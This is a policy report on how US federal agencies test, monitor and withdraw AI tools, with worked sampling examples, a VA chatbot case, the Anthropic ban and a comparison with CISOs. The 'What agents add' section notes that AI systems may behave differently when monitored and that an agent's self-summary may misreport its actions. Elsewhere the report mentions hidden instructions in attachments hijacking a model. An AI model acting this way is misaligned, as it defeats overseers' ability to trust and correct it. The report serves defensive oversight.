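The results may not carry over to an agency, partly because of how CAISI set up the tests. CAISI used a prompt from Z.ai on the math questions, and scores were 5–10% lower without it. That prompt did little more than tell the model how to format its answer, while an agency's standing instructions can be pages long. CAISI also ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers and cautioned that Z.ai's service or another host might produce different results, especially on security. CAISI's scores on one well-known coding benchmark tend to be lower than other evaluators', probably because of differences in instructions, surrounding software and computing budgets.

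CAISI also combines 15 benchmarks into one capability score per model. The method assumes that a model with ability θ succeeds on a task of difficulty δ with probability

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

and then finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit the results. On the scale of CAISI's charts, 400 more points means ten times the odds of success. Suppose the benefits tool handles 199 of every 200 applications without inventing a figure, which is odds of 199 to 1. If applications behaved like benchmark questions, a model 400 points higher would have odds of 1,990 to 1, or about one invented figure in every 2,000 applications.

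The formula implies that the more capable model is more likely to succeed at every task, but CAISI's own results include an exception. Opus 4.8 beat GPT-5.5 at fixing reported software bugs, 87.1% to 81.0%, but clearly lost at rewriting programs in another language. Neither gap is likely to be due to chance. If the models' ranking can reverse between two coding tests, a general score is weak evidence of how well they would handle benefit applications.

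### Central or local testing

The strongest reason to test centrally is that experts are scarce. One good team can build a simulated office and an automated attacker and improve them with each new model, while two dozen small teams would mostly repeat published tricks. A central evaluator can also get a model before release, when the developer can still fix it. Developers are much more likely to cooperate with one government body than with dozens of agencies.

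But a central team can make a mistake that spreads to every agency. It is also a single target for political pressure, and the June pause shows how quickly officials can cut off its reports. Agencies that do no testing of their own would then have little to rely on besides the developer's claims.

The people who do a job know which errors matter. A caseworker would notice that a tool had counted a one-time payment as monthly income, while a security expert at CAISI might not. Local testing also keeps responsibility with the official who accepts the risk. A GSA test that included no benefit applications is a poor defense of a wrong denial. A favorable central result may even do harm if a busy program uses it as an excuse to skip its own test.

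On balance, agencies should share tests of the model and run their own tests of the use case. The benefits office could borrow a hijacking test from CAISI and use its caseworkers' limited hours to test the tool on a few hundred of its own applications. The two kinds of test overlap somewhat, because whether a hijacked tool can do any damage depends on what the agency has connected it to. The local team should therefore repeat a few of the shared test's attacks on the finished system.

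Some tests could combine the two, with a central team supplying the software and method and the agency supplying the cases and graders. The agreement between CAISI and GSA suggests a move toward this arrangement. The Federation of American Scientists' *Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking* proposes something similar for the Pentagon, with a central benchmarking hub that would consult the Chief AI Officer Council.

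None of this helps much if officers can't see the central results. *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* argued in October 2026 that people should accept important AI outputs on the basis of verifiable evidence, not faith in an institution. The same applies to evaluations, because an officer who hears only that the government has tested a model doesn't know which version it tested, whether the safeguards were on, or what the testers were looking for.

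Full publication would be best for most results, but a short confidential notice to chief AI officers would solve much of the problem. It could name the model version and settings, list the kinds of behavior tested, and warn of any weakness that should change how an agency uses the model. For example, if the benefits office knew that a model often obeys instructions hidden in PDFs, it could keep the model away from applicants' attachments, and the notice wouldn't have to reveal the attack. Until such notices exist, an officer can ask the vendor to disclose the government's findings as a condition of the purchase. If the vendor refuses or cites a nondisclosure agreement, the officer should treat the model as untested on those points.

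## Monitoring and withdrawing deployed systems

A model that passes its tests in March can behave differently by June because the vendor has updated it, the agency has changed its instructions, or people have started asking about new topics. For high-impact AI, OMB therefore requires agencies to "conduct testing and periodic human review of AI use cases, where feasible", looking for harm to performance and security and for possible violations of privacy and civil rights law. Agencies must also design their monitoring to detect unforeseen circumstances, changes to the system, and changes in the data or the context of use.

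The words "where feasible" qualify the testing and human review but not the requirement to detect changes. A program with no spare staff could argue that human review isn't feasible, but it would still need some way to notice an update.

OMB doesn't define "feasible" or say who decides what is. This matters because a program can claim that review isn't feasible without the written finding or report to OMB that a waiver requires. An officer could require programs that make this claim to put it in writing and estimate how many hours review would take.

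The memo also sets no schedule, sample size or acceptable error rate, so the chief AI officer, who sets up the process, has a lot of freedom to decide what monitoring means. The officer also has little settled practice to copy. For the NIST publication *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) reviewed 87 papers and held three workshops, including one for 33 federal experts. They found wide agreement that monitoring is necessary, but best practices, tested methods and even common terms were still at an early stage.

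### An arrangement a small office could run

Suppose the benefits office has a chatbot on its public website that answers questions about eligibility and deadlines in 50,000 conversations a month. To monitor it, the office first needs a log of each conversation that records the question, the answer, any documents the chatbot looked up, the time, and the versions of the model and its standing instructions. These details are often stored in different systems, a problem Rao and colleagues also heard about, so each conversation should have one ID that appears in all of them. The logs will contain personal information, so the office should limit who can read them.

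Each week a caseworker reads a random sample of 100 conversations and grades them against the list of failures the office wrote before launch.

Software can check every conversation for a few specific problems. The simplest checks are often the most useful for the effort. For example, software can flag any filing deadline that differs from the official table or any form number that doesn't exist. A second language model can look for subtler failures, such as an answer that agrees with a user's mistaken belief about the rules.

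The office should also make it easy for people to report bad answers. One workshop participant warned that people ignore pop-up surveys or answer them only when they are unhappy. The number of reports is therefore a poor measure of the failure rate, but a single report can reveal a kind of failure that nobody thought to look for. Staff who answer the phones and handle appeals are another good source of reports, since someone who missed a deadline because of the chatbot is more likely to complain to a person than to click a button.

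The office also keeps a fixed set of perhaps 200 questions with known answers. It runs them after every announced update, and once a week in case the vendor makes one without announcing it. If the chatbot gets 196 right one week and 180 the next, and nobody at the agency has changed anything, the vendor probably changed something. Someone has to correct the answer key whenever the benefit rules change, or the test will mark right answers wrong.

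None of this helps unless somebody can act on the results. A participant in the NIST workshops asked, "If anything is found, who can act on it?" The office should name one person who can switch the chatbot off, and a deputy for nights and holidays, and write down the conditions for doing so in advance. GAO, which OMB's memo doesn't cover, has a regular process for its own tools. Under its *AI Strategy* (2026), an internal AI council uses pilots and monitoring results to recommend whether to expand, modify or end each use. GAO rates its own maturity in every part of the strategy as "foundational" or "developing", so this is more a plan than a proven method.

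The government may issue more advice on responding to AI failures. The slides for NIST's *AI Incident Response* workshop list planned recommendations for handling AI misuse and malfunction, but these would focus on harm to national security and public safety. They may not cover errors such as giving someone the wrong benefits deadline.

Finally, the office needs a fallback. For the chatbot, this could be a plain web page with deadlines and a phone number. The screening tool from the earlier examples is harder to replace. If it saves ten minutes on each of 40,000 applications a year, switching it off adds about 128 hours of work a week, or between three and four full-time caseworkers. A manager who doesn't have those people will be slow to switch it off, even if monitoring shows a problem. A partial fallback may be more realistic, such as going back to an older version or sending only handwritten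 applications to caseworkers. The office should try the fallback for a morning before relying on it.

### Example 1: reading 100 conversations a week

Suppose the chatbot fails in 0.1% of its conversations, or about 50 a month. The chance that 100 random conversations contain no failure is 0.999^100, or about 90.5%, so the caseworker has about a 9.5% chance of seeing a failure in any week. On average, the first one would appear after 10 or 11 weeks, by which time the chatbot would have given about 120 bad answers.

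A larger sample would help, but the office would have to read about 3,000 conversations to have a 95% chance of seeing a failure within one week. At five minutes each, that would take 250 hours, compared with a little over eight hours for 100 conversations.

The small sample is better at revealing a sharp decline. If an update raises the failure rate to 1%, the chance of seeing at least one failure in a week rises to 63%. But one failure is weak evidence of a decline, because it would happen in nearly one week in ten at the old rate. Two or more failures in the same week are a better alarm. This happens in about 0.5% of weeks at the old rate and about 26% at the new rate, so the office would have roughly a 70% chance of getting that alarm within four weeks of the update.

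Four weeks is a long time when the chatbot gives about 500 bad answers a month. The fixed test set would probably show the change sooner, if its questions cover what the update broke.

### Example 2: an automated detector

Suppose a month's 50,000 conversations include 50 bad ones, and a detector catches 90% of bad conversations but wrongly flags 1% of good ones.

| | Bad conversations | Good conversations | Total |
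|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 45 | about 500 | about 545 |
| Not flagged | 5 | about 49,450 | about 49,455 |

Only 45 of the 545 alerts are real failures, about one in 12. Checking all 545 at five minutes each takes about 45 hours a month. This is still a good use of time, because reading 545 random conversations would turn up about half a failure on average.

Reviewers may get used to false alarms, and someone who has dismissed 11 alerts in a row may not read the twelfth carefully. The office could make the detector stricter, so that it catches only 70% of the failures but wrongly flags just 0.1% of good conversations. It would then raise about 85 alerts, 35 of them real, and checking all of them would take seven hours. Whether to accept missing ten more failures depends on what the failures are. Catching clumsy wording isn't worth an extra 38 hours of checking, but catching wrong filing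 deadlines probably is.

If a detector misses five failures among more than 49,000 good conversations, reading conversations at random will almost never reveal them. A better check is to add 50 known bad conversations to a copy of the logs and count how many the detector flags, though this only shows how well it finds familiar failures.

### Which logs an agency has to keep

All of these methods depend on logs being available when someone needs them. Federal records law does less to preserve them than an officer might expect. According to the National Archives' *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials*, using an AI platform does not by itself create a federal record, and whether something is a record depends mainly on what the agency does with it. Will (2026), in *Agencies can use some AI without creating records, memo says*, dates the guidance to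 August 2026.

| Material | Likely status |
|---|---|
| A prompt saved in an agency system and used for official purposes | Federal record |
| An AI output saved in an agency system and used for official business | Federal record |
| A log of AI use that the agency relies on in an investigation | Federal record |
| A log that an employee keeps only as a personal reminder | Personal file |
| A conversation that only the vendor has stored | Not necessarily a record |

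Monitoring is difficult because people often discover a failure months later, when the evidence needed to explain it may be gone. If a caseworker pastes an invented income figure into a letter, the letter is a record, but the conversation that produced the figure may exist only on the vendor's computers, and the agency may have no legal duty to keep it. The National Archives also allows agencies to destroy some "intermediary" records once the next version exists. That could include the model's draft, which would show whether the error came from the model or the caseworker.

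An officer can fix most of this without new rules. The National Archives lets agencies decide what their business and legal needs require them to keep, and says they should treat that material as a record. An officer can argue that monitoring is such a need. Logs that staff use to review a chatbot are also in official use, which supports treating them as records. For the screening tool, the office should keep the logs at least until applicants can no longer appeal.

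The logs hold sensitive details about the public, so keeping them all forever would be a mistake. A sensible compromise is to keep all conversations for a few months and those involving a failure or a disputed decision for much longer.

### Chat tools at Veterans Affairs

Health care staff at the Department of Veterans Affairs can use two general chatbots with patient information: VA GPT, which the department built, and Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat. The department labeled neither high-impact, so OMB's monitoring requirement didn't apply. The VA Office of Inspector General warned of a patient safety risk in January 2026 in its *Review of VHA's Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026) and published the full findings on June 11.

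Staff were using the chatbots for clinical work. The VA Office of Inspector General's *Review of Generative Artificial Intelligence Chat Tools for Clinical Use* (2026) examined 135 prompts that employees had shared with one another and classed 79 as clinical, including 56 for writing clinical notes. The department labels its ambient scribe, which does a similar job, as high-impact. Leaders explained why the chatbots lacked that label by comparing them to search engines. The inspectors rightly called this analogy flawed, since a search engine finds existing pages while a chatbot writes new text that can end up in a patient's record.

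The department also had no way to tell which records staff had written with AI. Inspectors searched its patient safety reporting system, which receives about 180,000 reports a year, and found no mention of AI. Thousands of employees were discussing these tools, so AI probably contributed to at least one error or near miss. Staff likely didn't mention it because they record what happened to the patient, and the reporting form had no category for AI. The department's National Center for Patient Safety had asked for one in 2025, but the Defense Health Agency, which shares the system, hadn't made a formal decision.

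The inspectors cited a separate study in which 1.5% of an AI's output in clinical documentation was invented, and 44% of those inventions were serious enough to affect diagnosis or treatment if nobody corrected them. If the 1.5% is a share of sentences and errors are independent, a 30-sentence note would have about an 18% chance of containing at least one serious invention. The study didn't test the department's chatbots, and the inspectors found a risk but didn't identify an injured patient, though the department couldn't have shown that its chatbots' error rate was lower.

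The chief AI officer's team hosted an online forum about VA GPT that had 10,997 active users in 90 days and 1,303 posts and replies, some of which presumably described bad answers. But the team and the department's National AI Institute, which also promoted the tools, had not coordinated with the patient safety center when they introduced them. Reading the forum each week and passing on possible safety problems would have been a way to monitor the tool with little effort.

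One AI leader told the inspectors that the guidance was to minimize bureaucracy and "push risk management down to the lowest reasonable level." This fairly describes OMB's memo, but for an individual doctor it means checking each note without learning that colleagues elsewhere have seen the same error.

Because of the January warning, the patient safety center gained a seat on an AI assessment subcommittee and plans to add an AI category to the reporting system and teach staff to use it. The inspector general also recommended that the department define which clinical uses it allows, consider extending the scribe's safeguards to the chatbots, and include AI in its safety monitoring. The department's health chief agreed with the last two recommendations and agreed "in principle" with the first.

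Neither chatbot could search the web during the review, but the department later reported that Copilot Chat could. Web search can make answers more current, but it also exposes the model to text that anyone could have written. Running a fixed set of clinical questions before and after the change would have shown whether the answers improved.

The inspectors themselves used Copilot Chat to review interview transcripts and documents, and checked its output against the originals. They didn't consider this use high-impact, which seems right, but writing clinical notes probably calls for a stricter classification.

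### Officials' disagreement over human review

At a conference in October 2026, Agriculture Department official Rudolf Rojas said staff cuts had made human review "untenable". He said AI tools would have to do the work "and then report back to us", Will reported.

The arithmetic supports Rojas on constant review. Reading all 50,000 conversations the benefits chatbot has each month, at five minutes each, would take 4,167 hours, the work of about 28 people. But reading 100 a week takes one person about a day, so a shortage of staff doesn't justify ending review when an agency can sample conversations instead.

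Rojas wanted AI agents to have "minimal privileges" and a minimal role, and would let them run without a person only where the agency had a strong risk management framework and had analyzed and separated its networks. He also proposed continuous monitoring of the networks and tools. Network monitoring can detect an agent contacting an unfamiliar server, but not a letter that misstates a farmer's eligibility for a loan. An agency that relied on network monitoring alone would miss most of the failures discussed here.

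Other officials at the event took different views. Ajay Phogat of Customs and Border Protection supported human review and compared deploying AI to giving a child a gun, because the adult remains responsible for what happens. Bill Watkins of the National Nuclear Security Administration said his agency uses only specific models and monitors them continuously so that it can trust their output. Limiting the number of models is practical for a small team, since each one needs its own test results. The Library of Congress has created an "AI ops" role to handle operations for employees who build AI tools.

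These positions are closer than they sound. Rojas and Phogat would probably agree that nobody needs to approve a meeting summary, and that someone should approve an action that cuts off a family's income. The harder cases are in between, where a tool makes many individually minor decisions. For those, reviewing a sample of decisions and offering an easy appeal is probably the best an understaffed agency can do.

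### What agents add

If an agent fails, finding the failure in next week's sample may be too late. If the benefits office lets an agent process applications from start to finish, the office needs three additional controls.

The first is a record of the agent's actions: each file it opened or changed, each message it sent, and the account it used. This record should come from the mail server and the case database, because an agent's own summary may be wrong or incomplete. Rao and colleagues describe how some AI systems seem to behave differently when they are being monitored, and independent records help with that problem too. The agent should also have its own account, because if it uses a caseworker's, the log will show the caseworker's name beside everything the agent did.

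The agent also needs narrow permissions. It could read new applications and save draft letters in one folder, with no access to payments, outgoing mail or other applicants' files. If an instruction hidden in an attachment takes over the agent, the agent can spoil some drafts but can't email anyone's records.

Finally, a person should approve any step that the office can't easily undo, such as sending a denial. Suppose the agent handles 2,000 applications a month and 300 lead to a denial. At five minutes each, approving those letters would take 25 hours a month. If each application involved 30 steps and every step needed approval, caseworkers would face 60,000 requests a month and would soon click "yes" without reading. The approval screen should show the letter and the supporting documents, since a caseworker who sees only the agent's explanation will tend to agree with it.

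An office can require fewer approvals if it makes more steps reversible. For example, it could hold outgoing letters until the evening and keep deleted files for 30 days.

Stopping an agent should be simple if the agency controls its account, because staff can disable the account without waiting for the vendor. They then have to deal with any work the agent left half finished. For example, an agent that stops after closing an old case but before opening the new one could leave a family with no case. Staff can use the record of the agent's actions to find which cases to repair.

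Government advice on this is still developing. In January 2026, NIST asked the public for methods to limit and monitor AI agents' access to the systems around them, as a basis for future voluntary guidelines.

### The government's break with Anthropic

On February 27, 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, including its Claude models, which gave agencies a large, unplanned test of withdrawal. PBS's *Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic tech* reports that Anthropic had sought assurances that the Pentagon would not use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon had refused its terms. Because the order was not a response to anything Claude had done, the episode shows how fast agencies can remove a model but not whether they can recognize when a model should be removed.

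Accounts of the deadline to stop using Anthropic differ. PBS reports that most agencies had to stop immediately and the Pentagon had six months, while The Star's *State Department switches to OpenAI as US agencies start phasing out Anthropic* (2026) describes a six-month phase-out for the Pentagon and other agencies. FedScoop's *NASA chatbots, Treasury coding, OPM drafting* reports that most of the civilian agencies that commented acted within days.

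| Agency | Use of Claude | How quickly it acted | Replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| State | StateChat, its internal chatbot | By March 3, with a March 6 deadline for employees' custom tools | OpenAI's GPT-4.1 |
| Treasury | Coding, by about 100 engineers | Within days | OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini, with xAI's Grok in testing |
| Health and Human Services | Department-wide access | Immediately, as a temporary measure | None named |
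| Office of Personnel Management | Drafting, summaries and decision support, in a test phase | Shortly after the announcement | None named |
| International Trade Administration | Planned automation of reports and charts | Within days | None named |
| Federal Housing Finance Agency | Not stated | Announced on March 2 | None named |
| NASA | One pilot chatbot and one planned chatbot | Promised to finish within six months | None named |
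| Defense | Built into military platforms, among other uses | Ordered removal within 180 days of March 6 | Not stated |

Replacing Claude was easiest where staff used it directly and had alternatives. A Treasury spokesman told FedScoop that the engineers' move had "proceeded easily", and the Office of Personnel Management had barely started using Claude. StateChat could already work with several models, and a source familiar with it said the order had shown that this was the right approach.

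Replacing a model quickly can change a tool's behavior. The State Department's StateChat went from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to GPT-4.1, an older model. Defense One (2026) reported that the new model's training data ended in May 2024, 13 months earlier than Claude's. A diplomat asking about a foreign government could now get an answer that was correct in early 2024 but had since become outdated, stated as confidently as before. The department had only a few days to test for this, and it isn't clear whether it did. A chief AI officer with a fixed test set could at least have warned employees which kinds of questions the new model handled worse.

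Finding every use of Claude was harder. FedScoop reviewed inventories from 20 agencies and found that about half mentioned Claude or Anthropic, which it called almost certainly an undercount. Treasury's inventory didn't mention Claude, although about 100 engineers were using it. Veterans Affairs bought a cybersecurity tool from Andesite AI, and the tool used Claude through Amazon's cloud. A search of the department's contracts for "Anthropic" might therefore have missed it.

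After the order, Health and Human Services immediately switched off employees' direct access to Claude. The chief AI officer's office then told the department's technology chiefs to find out which other systems depended on Anthropic and what could replace them, but not to change anything yet. This was sensible, because hasty changes could have broken systems. It would have been better to already have a list of the dependent systems, which an officer can build by asking each program which model its tool uses and which company runs it.

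Courts have since ruled both ways. Judge Rita Lin halted the government-wide ban on March 26 (CBS News, *Judge blocks Pentagon from labeling Anthropic AI a "supply chain risk"*) and in August struck down the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk (Axios, *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*, 2026). But on September 25, an appeals court in Washington voted 2–1 to uphold the Pentagon's exclusion of Claude under a 2018 procurement law (opinion summarized in Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label*, 2026). Anthropic has asked the court to reconsider (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). It is unclear how many civilian agencies have gone back to Claude, or whether the Pentagon met its own September 2 deadline for removing it.

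A withdrawal over model behavior would probably be slower. In February the order came from the president, so no program manager could resist it by arguing that the backlog was too long or that a caseworker checks every answer. If the screening tool began inventing figures, a chief AI officer would have to prove it and then persuade someone to act, and the vendor might dispute the test. The officer would also have to test the replacement before switching, since another model might invent as many figures.

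## How the role compares with the chief information security officer

When an agency's software has a dangerous flaw, the chief information security officer (CISO) rarely has to prove the danger alone. *CISA gives federal agencies until Thursday to address exploited PHP flaws* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported on October 27 that the cybersecurity agency CISA had given agencies two days to address flaws in PHP, a programming language behind many websites, that attackers were already exploiting. A program manager might not want to interrupt a website that week, but the CISO could point to CISA's order. A chief AI officer who finds that a screening tool invents income figures has no such order to point to.

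Congress has given CISOs much of the authority that chief AI officers lack, so the CISOs' experience is a good guide to how much that authority would help.

| | CISO | Chief AI officer |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | An act of Congress | An OMB memo |
| Primary duty | Information security, by law | Promoting AI and overseeing its risks, often alongside another job |
| Office and resources | Must head an office with the resources for the job | No office required |
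| Reporting line | Acts for the chief information officer, who reports to the agency head | Advises the agency head |
| Standards | NIST's catalog of security controls | Seven minimum practices for high-impact uses, with no error limits |
| Approval before use | Authorization to operate, for every information system | Testing and a signed risk acceptance, for high-impact uses |
| Monitoring tools | CISA's Continuous Diagnostics and Mitigation program | No government-wide tools |
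| Incident reporting | To a federal center, and to Congress within seven days if the incident is major | No equivalent center or deadline |
| Outside audit | Independent evaluation every year | Occasional reviews by GAO and inspectors general |

### What the law gives a CISO

The CISO's role comes from the Federal Information Security Modernization Act of 2014 (FISMA), which updated a similar 2002 law. FISMA requires each agency's chief information officer to name a senior security official (44 U.S.C. § 3554). That official must have suitable training and experience, treat information security as their primary duty, and head an office with the "mission and resources" to help the agency comply. A CISO can take on other work, but an agency can't lawfully make security a secondary duty, whereas many agencies have made AI oversight one.

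Congress also requires each agency's yearly performance plan to describe the budget, staff and training its security program needs. This puts any shortage in writing, though it doesn't guarantee the money.

A less obvious provision may matter more in a dispute. The agency head must ensure that senior officials carry out their security duties "as directed" by the official with delegated authority, normally the chief information officer. The CISO acts on that official's behalf, so if the head of a benefits program ignores a security requirement, the CISO can call on someone with a legal right to give directions. M-25-21 has no similar provision for AI.

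On paper, the chief AI officer has a shorter reporting line to the agency head than the chief information security officer (CISO) does. A chief information officer reports directly to the agency head under section 3506 of the U.S. Code, *Federal agency responsibilities*. The CISO is one level below the chief information officer.

The CISO's powers do not extend to most model behavior. The law defines information security as protection from "unauthorized" access, use, disclosure, disruption, modification or destruction. If a veteran asks a public chatbot for a filing deadline and gets the wrong one, no one has done anything unauthorized, so the CISO would have little legal basis for ordering a fix.

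### The controls and approvals around the CISO

The CISO's daily work relies on NIST's Special Publication 800-53, a catalog of safeguards called controls. One control, "least privilege", means giving each account only the access it needs. Agencies rate a system's potential impact as low, moderate or high, start with the matching set of controls, and adjust it. An assessor can then check whether each control is in place.

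The closest equivalent for model behavior is OMB's list of minimum practices, which gives an assessor much less to check.

NIST is adapting its security catalog to AI through a project called *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* (2025), which had "AI" in its name until October 20, 2026. An overlay is a selection of controls tailored to one kind of system. NIST plans overlays for generative AI, predictive AI, single agents, groups of agents, and AI developers.

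Progress has been slow. NIST aimed to issue the first public draft early in fiscal 2026, which began in October 2025. In January it published an outline for the predictive AI volume and moved the target to the fiscal third quarter, which ended on June 30. After the October update, the project page still listed only a concept paper and that outline. NIST (2026) expects to finish the series in 2027 if it has the resources, with the volume on agents last. An officer who needs to secure a chatbot or an agent this winter will have to adapt the general catalog with little help.

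One of the outline's two examples is a tool that scans résumés, predicts which candidates will succeed, and automates the first round of screening. The proposed controls would limit who can change the tool, test changes in a separate environment, and log what happens. They would help stop an applicant from tampering with the scores, but they would not reveal whether an untampered tool ranks good applicants too low, because the overlays aim to protect confidentiality, integrity and availability. One proposed control is called "predictable behavior", but in NIST's catalog that term refers to how a system handles invalid inputs.

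An information system also needs an authorization to operate. Agency staff write a security plan, assess the controls, and list the remaining weaknesses with dates for fixing them. A senior official reads these documents and decides whether to accept the risk. The CISO often oversees the process without making the decision. When GAO looked at the process in 2016, for example, the CISO's office at the Labor Department reviewed security plans and checked a sample of the controls.

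The benefits office's screening tool would also need this authorization, since it is an information system. It could pass every check on passwords and encryption and still produce made-up income figures, a problem that M-25-21 leaves to the separate risk acceptance. But an agency can require programs to include their behavior tests in the authorization documents, so that a second official would at least see the results.

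### Orders, lists and sensors from CISA

FISMA lets the secretary of homeland security, acting through CISA, issue binding operational directives to civilian agencies. *Authority and functions of the Director and the Secretary* (44 U.S.C. § 3553) lets OMB revise or repeal a directive that conflicts with its policies. The secretary can also issue an emergency directive, which can require an agency to take any lawful action on a system that faces a substantial security threat. Neither kind of directive covers national security systems.

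Deadlines for fixing security flaws have become much shorter. The first directive under the 2014 law, issued in May 2015, gave agencies 30 days to fix critical flaws in systems connected to the internet. On June 10, 2026, CISA (2026) issued Binding Operational Directive 26-04, which combines and updates two older directives on fixing flaws. The shortest deadline is now three days, according to HSToday's *CISA Issues New Directive*. CyberScoop reported that deadlines were shortened partly because AI helps people find and exploit flaws faster.

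Agencies decide how urgently to fix a security flaw based on whether the affected system is exposed to the public, whether attackers already use the flaw, whether they can automate the attack, and how much control it gives them (Smith, 2026, *CISA Orders Federal Civilian Agencies to Prioritize Vulnerability Patching by Risk*). Lower-risk flaws can wait. This arrangement is sensible for a small staff and would suit AI oversight too.

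CISA keeps a public list, the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalog, for the second criterion. It launched the list in 2021 and required agencies to report their progress on each entry, but did not penalize those that missed a deadline, according to SecurityWeek's *CISA Directs Federal Agencies to Prioritize Security Patches Based on Risk*. CISA officials have cited a Verizon report that found only 26% of listed vulnerabilities fully fixed. That figure covers many kinds of organizations, so it doesn't measure federal compliance, but it does show that listing a flaw often isn't enough to get it fully fixed.

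Model behavior has no equivalent of the directives or the list. OMB's memos bind agencies, but they set general practices and don't identify specific faulty models. President Trump's February order against Anthropic named a company, but not because of faulty outputs.

The Continuous Diagnostics and Mitigation program supplies agencies with tools that find the devices, software and user accounts on their networks and look for known weaknesses. Congress authorized CISA's parent department to provide such technology when an agency asks. A CISO can use the tools to find a server running an outdated program, but they can't detect that a chatbot's answers about deadlines have gotten worse. No shared federal tool seems to do that, so each chief AI officer's office has to build its own checks.

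CISA's rules reach vendors less directly. The June directive does not apply to contractors, but CISA told agencies to review their contracts with companies that support or run their systems, according to Wiley Rein's *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026). FedRAMP (2026), the program that approves cloud services for federal use, made matching rules mandatory for cloud companies by December 7, 2026. Because most commercial language models run in the cloud, these rules should speed up repairs to the software around the models, but they give vendors no deadline for making a model more truthful.

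Two other parts of the system help CISOs learn from each other's problems. A federal incident center collects reports from agencies, warns them about threats and gives them technical help, under the U.S. Code's *Federal information security incident center*. Each year, an inspector general or outside auditor must also evaluate every agency's security program and test a representative sample of its systems. The evaluators use common measures, the *FY 2025 IG FISMA Reporting Metrics* (2025), which OMB developed with the council of federal inspectors general (CIGIE). Chief AI officers have no comparable source of warnings or ratings.

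### What 24 CISOs told GAO

Legal authority did not give CISOs control. GAO's *Federal Chief Information Security Officers* (2016) reviewed the security policies of the 24 large agencies and surveyed and interviewed their CISOs. It checked whether each agency's policies gave the CISO a role in 11 activities, such as testing controls and responding to incidents.

Thirteen agencies' policies left at least one of the 11 activities out of the CISO's role. Contingency planning was the most common gap, at seven agencies, followed by oversight of contractors' systems, at six. Treasury's policies left out seven activities. Some of these gaps existed in policy but not in practice. The Justice Department's CISO, for example, said her office regularly reviewed contingency plans even though no policy required it to. The gap at the US Agency for International Development was more serious, because its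 CISO had no way to verify that contractors were meeting security requirements.

The CISOs' answers about their own authority are more relevant to AI:

| Obstacle | CISOs it hindered to a large or moderate extent, out of 24 | Similar problem for a chief AI officer |
|---|---|---|
| Operations competing with security | 18 | A program keeps a faulty tool running because of its backlog |
| Coordinating with bureaus | 13 | Two bureaus label the same tool differently |
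| Coordinating with other offices | 12 | Contracting staff sign before anyone asks for test rights |
| Getting information from contractors | 12 | A developer doesn't announce a model update |
| Overseeing people who report to someone else | 12 | Program staff run the tests and grade them |
| Overseeing IT contractors | 12 | A reseller doesn't control the model it sells |
| Place in the hierarchy | 10 | A program head outranks the officer |
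| Getting information from bureaus | 9 | An inventory entry omits the model's name |

Chief AI officers would recognize many of the CISOs' complaints. One CISO said that officials in the department's bureaus accepted more risk than the department's own standards allowed. OMB's preference for accepting AI risk at the lowest appropriate level could cause the same problem. Another said that program offices often challenged the CISO's authority over contractors because they wanted to protect the business relationship. One CISO reported that even when contracts required contractors to provide security information, getting it could still be very difficult.

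CISOs had an obvious reason to say they needed more power, but nine said their place in the hierarchy was no obstacle at all. Only two said the same about competition from operations, so an AI officer with a higher rank might still lose the argument with a program that has 10,000 applications waiting. The 24 accounts are short and can't show how often disputes ended badly.

### What has changed since 2016

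GAO made 33 recommendations to the 13 agencies, each to define some part of the CISO's role clearly. The agencies took eight and a half years to carry them all out, though the changes mostly involved adding text to policies. GAO confirmed the last one, at the Transportation Department, in February 2025.

GAO also asked OMB to explain how agencies should make senior officials carry out their security duties, the provision that should help a CISO most in a dispute. OMB only partly agreed, arguing that prescriptive guidance might hamper agencies' missions, and had not satisfied GAO by March 2025. Chief information officers, the CISOs' superiors, faced similar uncertainty. GAO's *Federal Chief Information Officers* (2018) found that none of the 24 agencies had policies that fully covered the chief information officer's role.

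The yearly evaluations show some improvement from a poor start. GAO reported that most of the 24 large agencies lacked effective security programs in fiscal 2016. Inspectors general rated 18 of 23 civilian agencies "not effective" in fiscal 2021 and 15 in fiscal 2022, according to FEDweek's *GAO Calls FISMA Implementation ‘Mostly Ineffective’*. By then, agencies had been working under FISMA or its predecessor for 20 years.

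Results from individual agencies in fiscal 2025 are mixed at best. The inspector general at Health and Human Services (HHS OIG) reported that the department's program was "Not Effective" for the sixth year in a row. The Small Business Administration fell below the federal baseline in nine of ten areas but earned the top rating for incident response, according to FedScoop. Auditors have also found that agencies failed to complete required security steps for the computers that control physical equipment (Starks, 2026, *Here's how experts think CISA should tell agencies to protect OT*).

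These ratings measure how mature an agency's security processes are, so an agency rated "not effective" may still have avoided a serious breach. Executive Gov reports that some agencies and inspectors general told GAO that certain measures weren't useful. It also reports that GAO has asked OMB to improve the measures, partly so that they account for an agency's size and workforce. The ratings also can't show how bad federal security would have been without FISMA.

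The law has been of some use. Congress knows from the yearly evaluations that the health department's security program has fallen short six times in a row. There is no comparable record for the department's AI oversight. A requirement for outside evaluation might help a chief AI officer more than a grander title would, since the officer could show a poor rating to an agency head who would rather not hear about the problem.

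### How far the analogy holds

A typical software flaw is a mistake in particular lines of code. Researchers can give it a number, list the affected versions and demonstrate it, and the vendor can release a patch. A scanner can then check which servers have the patch. Some flaws are harder to pin down.

An invented income figure differs from a software flaw because there may be no particular line of code to correct. Suppose the screening tool's vendor promises a fix that reduces the error rate from one application in 200 to one in 400. The benefits office would need to run about 9,400 applications through each version, using separate random samples, to have an 80% chance of detecting that improvement. Grading all 18,800 at five minutes each would take more than 1,500 hours, so the office could not confirm the fix within days. The new version might also make some other error more often.

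People can disagree about whether a model behavior is a fault. A blunt answer may strike one user as honest and another as rude, and a filter that makes a chatbot safer for the public could make it useless to a police analyst. Security staff have disputes too, but few people would deny that letting a stranger read payroll records is a fault.

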